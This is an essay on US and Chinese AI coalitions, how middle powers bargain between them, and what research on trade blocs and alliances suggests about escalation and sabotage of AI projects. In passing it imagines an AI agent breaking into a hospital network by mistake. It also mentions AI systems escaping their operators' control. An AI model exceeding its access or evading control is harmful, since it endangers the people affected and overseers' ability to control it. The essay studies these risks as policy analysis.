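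*Brokerage in the Black Box* compares South Korea, Singapore and India by asking the same questions about each, which is a better method than collecting anecdotes. But all three belong to Pax Silica, and each has something that is hard to find elsewhere. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, Singapore is a hub for trade and finance, and India has 1.4 billion potential customers. The comparison can help explain how a well-placed country acts as a broker, but it can't show what happens to a country with much less to offer. Because it includes no WAICO member, it also can't separate the value of brokerage from the value of being Washington's partner.

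### The Cold War conditions applied to AI

India, Egypt and Yugoslavia did best in the Cold War when they had something both superpowers wanted, had a believable alternative, and could use what they received, and when the donors did not coordinate.

Kazakhstan, the Emirates and Indonesia clearly meet the first condition. India meets it less well than it did in the 1950s, because China, its neighbour and rival, has no comparable wish to make it a showcase.

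AI differs most from steel in the alternatives open to a buyer. At a forum in Tashkent in August, Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said that American companies offer cutting-edge chips and models while China offers much cheaper open-source ones, and that "we would like to have access to both", Eurasianet reported. Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement and is courting American investment. But the products Khodjaev described complement each other, and a buyer who needs both has trouble using one seller's offer to get better terms from the other. Uzbekistan could threaten to use Qwen instead of a closed American model, but it could not credibly threaten to fill a large data centre with Chinese chips while China is short of them itself.

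Countries also differ in how much they can use. Kazakhstan has the electricity for large data centres, but only 19 were operating there in November, according to a count cited by ServerNews. It will have to import much of the expertise, as India did for its first steel plants. The Emirates can hire engineers from anywhere. India has plenty of engineers, although many of the best leave.

The United States and China do not coordinate their offers, which helps the countries between them. America's partners might coordinate theirs, however. If Pax Silica's members agree on common export controls, a country refused by an American supplier will find it harder to turn to a Dutch or Japanese one.

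On this record, third countries have some leverage over membership and models, where they lose little by refusing one side, but much less over chips. A country's money, minerals and market size seem to explain its access to chips better than its skill at playing the two sides against each other.

### Countries with little to trade

Most countries are in a weaker position than Kazakhstan. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Bingyu Wu of the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only about 32 countries hosted data centres specialised for AI. The $10 billion planned for Ekibastuz equals about 3 per cent of Kazakhstan's annual output, but most of Malawi's. Most people in Malawi have no electricity, so the country could do little with the chips if it got them. A superpower would also lose little if Malawi chose the other side.

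A poor country can still have bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is one of the world's poorest countries, but it mines most of the world's cobalt, and in December 2025 it signed a minerals partnership with the United States. Such a country may be able to bargain hard for roads or security, but it would struggle to turn its bargaining power into AI because it lacks the power supply and the engineers.

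For the poorest states, the most useful transfers are probably those that require no bargaining, such as open weights and services that run on a cheap phone. But their governments cannot control whether these continue. Togo, a WAICO member, can take part in discussions on standards, but it could do very little if China's new export controls stopped the release of better models.

Countries could pool their purchases, which would give sellers more reason to keep their business. But the experience with Covid-19 vaccines is a reason for caution. COVAX, a scheme through which rich and poor countries were supposed to buy vaccines jointly, planned to ship about 2 billion doses in 2021 and shipped less than half of that. Rich countries had already made their own deals with manufacturers, and India halted exports when its own cases soared. Joint purchasing works best when sellers need customers, because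 when supply is scarce, the richest members have reason to buy on their own.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford's AI governance researchers, proposes another option, in which countries outside the two superpowers combine their resources to develop advanced AI. Even if ten governments each contributed $3 billion a year, their combined $30 billion would be less than a tenth of the roughly $400 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested in 2025. They would also have to buy most of their chips under American licences, so they would still depend on the United States for hardware even if they had their own models.

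A pooled model would not have to be the best in the world to be worth having. Suppose a ministry values the best American model at 10 and the best open Chinese model at 8. If Washington cut it off, the ministry would switch to the Chinese model and lose 2, plus the cost of switching. A pooled model worth 7 would not help. But if Beijing had stopped publishing its best models, and the next-best open model was worth only 4, the pooled model would cut the loss from 6 to 3. It is a kind of insurance, and whether it is worth $30 billion a year depends on how likely both superpowers are to restrict access at the same time. The events of 2026 made that look less far-fetched than it had a year earlier.

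The poorest countries have little to contribute to such a project, so they would gain from it only if its members let them in. A group of middle powers might not treat them any better than a superpower that wants their vote.

Some writers have called for a non-aligned movement on AI, which would cost much less. If its members refused exclusivity together, Washington could not punish one of them without offending the rest. But each member would be tempted to accept exclusivity on its own. If ten countries wanted large data centres and Washington had licences for three, the first government to accept could expect a licence, and the holdouts could expect to share whatever was left. The campaign for a New International Economic Order won its vote at the UN in 1974 and then failed, partly because its members wanted different things. Countries that compete to host the same chips have interests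 at least as hard to reconcile.

### Whether hedging can last

There is a serious argument that countries can bargain this way only for a brief period, before AI becomes decisive. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. If so, a superpower would not give a hedging country access to its best systems, whatever that country offered, and computing power would be too valuable at home to export. Governments in the middle would then have to deal exclusively with one superpower or go without, and those that had aligned early would get access first.

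The American cutoff of June 2026 supports part of this argument. Officials judged two models too dangerous for foreigners to use, and no foreign government had anything to trade that prevented the cutoff. Cybersecurity strengthens the argument, because a country whose defenders are three months behind attackers in AI may be unable to stop them.

But the cutoff also weakens the case for early alignment, because Washington made no exception for its allies. Washington has meanwhile approved sales of fairly advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every chip is too valuable to share. If AI becomes as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects, a small country may not get access through either early alignment or hedging. Otherwise, hedging will continue to bring small benefits, mostly models, training and diplomatic courtesy.

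Chip licences will be the earliest sign of whether countries can keep working with both sides. If the United States starts to approve them only for governments that have left WAICO, hedging will become very difficult for any country that wants a large data centre. Kazakhstan would soon be affected because, on the reported figures, it still needs permission for 55,000 of the 100,000 chips it has announced.

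## Evidence on blocs, AI rivalry and escalation

If Washington made Kazakhstan leave WAICO, the two coalitions would overlap less and look more like Cold War blocs. Nobody can yet measure whether that would make the United States and China more likely to fight, but researchers have counted conflicts among earlier trade blocs and alliances, in some cases as far back as 1816. They mostly count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These include sending a warship to intimidate a neighbour, but not imposing a tariff.

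### Conflict inside a bloc

Members of the same trade bloc seem to fight each other less. Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse studied preferential trade arrangements since the Second World War in *Trade Blocs, Trade Flows, and International Conflict* (2000). These are agreements, such as customs unions, whose members give each other better access to their markets than outsiders get. Two countries in the same arrangement were less likely to have a military dispute, and the likelihood fell markedly as trade between them grew. The amount of trade made little difference to the likelihood of a dispute between countries that shared no arrangement.

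A companion study by Mansfield, Pevehouse and David Bearce covers trade arrangements from 1950 to 1985. According to Ohio State University's *Trade Agreements Help Prevent Military Conflicts, Study Shows* (2000), countries that shared an arrangement were 30 to 45 per cent less likely to have military disputes with each other. Only 2 per cent of their disputes became wars, compared with 11 per cent of those between other countries. On these figures, if a group of countries would have 100 disputes and 11 wars without an arrangement, it would have 55 to 70 disputes and about one war with an arrangement.

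Mansfield's explanation is that a formal agreement reassures governments that their trade will last, so they have more to lose by fighting. This is similar to Copeland's theory of trade expectations. But countries that already get on well are also more likely to sign trade agreements. The researchers controlled for military alliances and type of government, which deals with only part of this problem. The 2 per cent figure must also rest on very few wars.

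Pax Silica gives its members much less reassurance than a customs union would, because its declaration is non-binding and guarantees no one a supply of chips. The American cutoff of June 2026 applied to both members and non-members. The United States and China share no preferential trade arrangement, so these results offer little reassurance about relations between them.

### Conflict between blocs

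A trade bloc may bring peace to its members partly at the expense of outsiders. *Regionalism and conflict* (2016) models three countries that compete for imports. Two of them decide whether to go to war with each other, and then all three set their tariffs. In the model, a trade agreement makes war between its members less likely ("peace creation") but makes war between a member and an outsider more likely ("peace diversion"). *Insiders versus Outsiders* gives a plausible reason for peace diversion: an agreement can redirect trade to its members' advantage, and an excluded state may see this as a threat. It also notes that researchers have paid far more attention to peace among members than to relations with outsiders.

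The broadest statistical test is Maoz (2006), *Network Polarization, Network Interdependence, and International Conflict, 1816–2002*, which measures how far the world's alliances and trade divided into separate camps. Suppose ten countries form two alliances of five. The system is highly polarised if no country has ties to both alliances, and less polarised if three do. Maoz found more conflict worldwide when alliances were more polarised, but less when trade was more polarised. Economic interdependence was also associated with less conflict, while strategic interdependence, in which states' security depends on one another, was associated with more.

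The AI coalitions have features of both trade and security networks, so Maoz's results do not clearly predict their effect. A sharper division between the coalitions might do little harm if they remain arrangements for buying chips and securing minerals, but the results are more worrying if they turn into military blocs. The yearly data, from 1816 to 2002, also provide at most 187 observations of a single international system. Empires broke up and nuclear weapons appeared during that period, and the effect of polarisation is very hard to separate from changes like these. Other tests of the link between polarisation and military disputes have been inconclusive.

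Researchers have long disagreed about whether defensive alliances prevent attacks. Leeds (2003) argues in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* that potential attackers use alliances to judge who is likely to join a fight, so an alliance's effect depends on what its members have promised. Leeds found that a promise to defend the target made a dispute less likely, while a promise to support the attacker or stay neutral made one more likely. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports that Leeds and Jesse Johnson later examined defence agreements worldwide from 1816 to 2001 and found that countries with such agreements were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others.

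Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers challenged this in 2015. They tested whether conflict changed after states formed defensive alliances between 1816 and 2000. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015), new alliances before 1945 were associated with more disputes and more wars. After 1945 they were associated with fewer disputes, but not with fewer wars. The pre-1945 result fits the "steps to war" theory, in which an alliance alarms the other side and provokes hostile moves. But frightened states also seek allies, so some of these alliances may have been a response to a coming war. Kenwick and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully solve this problem.

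Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding survives many of their critics' changes to the research design, and that the change that does affect it is unsuitable for testing deterrence. They also think both theories could be partly right. James Morrow, in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, reanalysed both teams' data and found signs of when each might hold. Alliances seemed to provoke conflict only when the two sides had no recent history of conflict or alliances, and to deter it when they did.

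The United States and China have had repeated confrontations at sea and in the air, so Morrow's result implies that a new American defence pact in Asia would be more likely to deter China than to provoke it. But Pax Silica and WAICO contain no promise to defend anyone. Coalitions like these could still alarm the excluded superpower without helping to deter an attack on their members.

### Retaliation over chips and minerals

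The disputes over AI technology have so far been mostly economic. In a report carried by The Jerusalem Post on the draft American letter, Reuters says Washington would make countries choose in order to "starve China of resources" in the race for the most sophisticated AI. The phrase is Reuters's own and does not appear in the passages it quotes from the letter. China's embassy in Washington replied that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances".

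China had already retaliated by restricting minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration tightened controls on chip-making tools and advanced memory. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by Chinese firms already under those restrictions, and ten days later Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, but at the end of October the two governments agreed to suspend the most recent measures for a year.

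The short gaps between these moves are good evidence of retaliation, but the moves all came before Pax Silica existed, so they do not show that coalition building causes escalation. Washington set up the coalition partly because China had shown that it could use minerals to apply pressure. The truce suggests that mutual dependence can restrain both sides, since each had found that the other could hurt its industries quickly. If Pax Silica ends its members' dependence on Chinese minerals, China will lose a means of pressure, but Washington will also have less reason to hold back.

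Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a political-risk consultancy, calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026). But he doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the superpowers, because AI's future is so uncertain and Trump's policies may not last. He also questions whether AI is a zero-sum contest.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

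The two governments also began to talk more about AI in 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

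Only the American side has reported the most specific commitment from Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer, so it would be hard to accuse either army of breaking it.

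Joe Biden and Xi had reached an earlier, narrower agreement in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The two governments had also held an AI dialogue in Geneva that May and planned more meetings, but no second round is known to have taken place while Biden was in office. The announcement of a dialogue in September 2026 is therefore only modest evidence of lasting restraint.

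The incident channel could be useful because AI makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake. Beijing might suspect the CIA, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But this works only if Beijing answers the call and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

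### Would an excluded rival attack?

The case for expecting sabotage rests on the possibility that AI will become decisive for military power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then the head of the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence that could dominate it. The threatened country might first spy on the project, then have insiders corrupt a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply. If all that failed, it might bomb the data centre.

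*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff between rival states that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side expects the other to sabotage any bid for dominance, neither gains by rushing, and the threat alone may slow them both. The paper recommends that governments make this standoff safer, for example by building data centres far from cities and stating in advance which projects would provoke an attack.

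States have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025. None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and sounded out Moscow about it, but they did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases support the idea that a state will sabotage a weaker rival's project. They are much weaker evidence that China or the United States would bomb AI facilities on the other's territory. A cyberattack is easier to imagine, because the attacker can deny it and the other side can choose to believe the denial.

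A made-up example shows when China might attack an American AI project. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States came to dominate it through AI, and an attack would halve the chance of that happening. The attack also has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war in which China would lose 200, so the expected loss from war is 20. If Chinese leaders think the project is 30 per cent likely to succeed, an attack reduces their expected loss from domination by only 15, so they hold back. At 50 per cent, the reduction is 25 and they attack. The danger therefore rises as the project approaches success, when its owner will least want to stop.

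MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt the work. Rivals can probably do both easily while training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. The paper rates the risk of war as high in this scenario and under an American national project, medium under light regulation, and low under an international halt on frontier AI. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and both researchers favour the halt.

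Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), they doubt that states could identify a clear red line or be confident that sabotage would work. This is a serious weakness, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state has to attack based on a guess about a computer program. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information. That is true, but a state with poor information may attack a harmless project.

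Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build very powerful AI, in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about governments, because the players didn't face the real consequences of war. Their argument about espionage is better. If China can steal American research, racing will not give the United States much of a lead, and if it can't, China will fall behind and have more reason to attack.

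Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could be dangerous even if no one chooses to attack a data centre, because it could push armies to automate more of their decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might even be tempted to automate nuclear launches, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. But Rendall and colleagues also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, Beijing may currently see American chip controls more as an economic problem than as a threat to its survival, which makes an attack over them unlikely.

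### Whether allies would reassure a rival

An American project that included allies might frighten China less than one that Washington ran alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, other democracies and the leading Western companies would pay for huge computing clusters and train frontier models together. An American president would struggle to persuade Japan, France and Microsoft to join a surprise attack without the plan leaking. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of that information with Beijing without revealing how the model worked.

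Belfield ranks this allied project above a purely private one and a purely national one for peacefulness and for avoiding a hostile race, but below both for feasibility. Washington would probably keep the final say, and allies could only object or leave. More members would also give spies more ways in. Belfield's example is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the American atomic bomb project from Britain and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

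Belfield argues that a lead nobody can challenge would give the allies time to work carefully, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that cannot catch up has the most reason to attack before the project is finished. Belfield acknowledges that an adversary that cannot win can only accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalation. The allied project would exclude China and continue to restrict its access to chips, so the case for it depends on Beijing believing that the allies would restrain Washington.

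Sixteen governments planned the use of Marshall aid together, and Stalin took their cooperation as evidence of a hostile bloc. Beijing might see a joint AI project the same way. To avoid that, the partners would have to offer Beijing the kind of assurance Stalin never got, such as advance notice of training runs and a way to check that the notice is accurate.

Katzke and Futerman want both superpowers to hold back instead. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs for each state: 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same.

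That threshold is very low, but it depends on the assumption that winning alone is hardly better than both sides racing. A leader who valued winning alone at 9 would need to think the other side was at least 50 per cent likely to show restraint. American officials who expect AI to protect their country for decades may value winning even more highly. Katzke and Futerman argue that such officials underestimate the risks to the winner, which could lose control of the system or lose its democracy to whoever controlled the system. Their argument will persuade only governments that take those dangers seriously, and governments differ widely on that.

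### Sharing the gains with a rival

A promise to share AI's gains could make attack less attractive. In the earlier example, suppose the United States promised China enough to cut its loss from American dominance from 100 to 60. Even if the United States had a 50 per cent chance of success, an attack would then avert an expected loss of only 15, less than the 20 China would expect to lose by attacking. If China thought the promise had only an even chance of being kept, its expected loss from dominance would be 80, and an attack would avert an expected loss of exactly 20. In this example, the promise deters an attack only if China thinks Washington is more likely than not to keep it.

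*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on strategic benefit-sharing, lists what Washington could offer, including money, monitored access to American models, defensive technology and a place in discussions about testing or deploying new systems. A rival might get a narrow model for detecting disease outbreaks, or a general model one to three generations old. In return, the rival might stop certain dangerous projects and promise not to steal American models.

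The essay separates benefits that leave the balance of power roughly unchanged from those that strengthen the recipient, which it calls power-sharing. The first kind would probably not persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work, because China would be making a permanent concession in return for access that Washington could cancel. To make a deal worthwhile for China, the United States might have to give it some control over the most advanced American systems, or technology that would make China harder to attack.

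Several arrangements could make the promises more believable. The two sides could proceed in small steps, with China pausing a project but keeping the staff and chips it would need to restart if Washington cheated. Inspectors could check training runs. Each government could also deposit valuable assets with a third party, which would give them to the other side if the depositor broke the agreement. If Washington would save $30 billion by breaking its promise, a $40 billion deposit would remove the temptation, provided the third party could stop a superpower from taking the money back.

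This may stop working when it is most needed. If advanced AI made the United States immune to nuclear attack and enormously rich, it could break any promise with few consequences, and losing a deposit would hardly matter to it. China might foresee this and refuse a deal years in advance. The essay doesn't solve this problem. One partial answer is to give China enough power early on to protect itself later, but opponents of sharing worry about giving China that power.

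One objection to sharing is that it strengthens a rival. Bucknall and colleagues explain that even joint safety research can do this, because some methods for making a model safer also make it more capable. Cooperation might also reveal military secrets, help the side that is behind catch up, or let one partner hide a flaw in shared software. They conclude that verification and common protocols are among the safest areas for rivals to research together. The objection is much stronger for a programme that shared chips or frontier models with China.

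The Cold War offers some encouragement for modest exchanges. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Washington benefited too, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans, and the designs revealed little about the weapons. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the superpowers worked together on methods for checking nuclear limits. Few AI benefits fit this pattern as well, but methods for protecting models from theft, or for detecting when an AI system has escaped its operators' control, might come close.

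### Which features of a coalition raise the risk

The features that seem most likely to cause economic retaliation are not the same as those most likely to cause a war.

Sudden withdrawal is most clearly linked to economic retaliation. China responded to American restrictions within days in 2024 and 2025, and it was already able to restrict mineral exports. The link to violence is much weaker because the evidence comes mainly from Suez and Cuba. A donor could reduce the risk by giving notice and explaining what would restore access. Washington or Beijing may refuse to do so because notice would remove some of the surprise that makes a cutoff effective.

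Military commitments are the cause of armed disputes with the best statistical support, but their effect depends on what they promise. Promises to support an ally that attacks appear dangerous, and other research finds that pacts which also cover an ally's pre-emptive attack can increase violence, but promises to defend an ally may well deter attacks. Neither the US nor the Chinese AI coalition includes such promises. Nobody has comparable data on shared computing power that armies also use, so the case against military use of AI transfers rests mainly on the theory of the security dilemma.

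The evidence on whether exclusive blocs make conflict more likely is mixed. Conflict was more common when alliances were more polarised, but less common when trade was more polarised. The idea that trade blocs endanger outsiders comes mostly from theory. No military dispute is known to have begun because a country joined Pax Silica or WAICO. Exclusivity would probably become more dangerous if it convinced Chinese leaders that the United States meant to keep them permanently weak, or if it ended the trade in chips and minerals that gave both sides a reason to agree to a truce in 2025.

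A visible attempt to gain decisive military superiority through AI could be the most dangerous feature, but this claim has the least direct evidence. The nuclear precedents involve weaker targets, and the rest of the case is argument. The risk would depend more on whether coalition members' chips and money went into such a project than on how many countries joined. China would have little reason to fear a Kazakh data centre that sorts tax records, but it could target one that helps to train an American military superintelligence.
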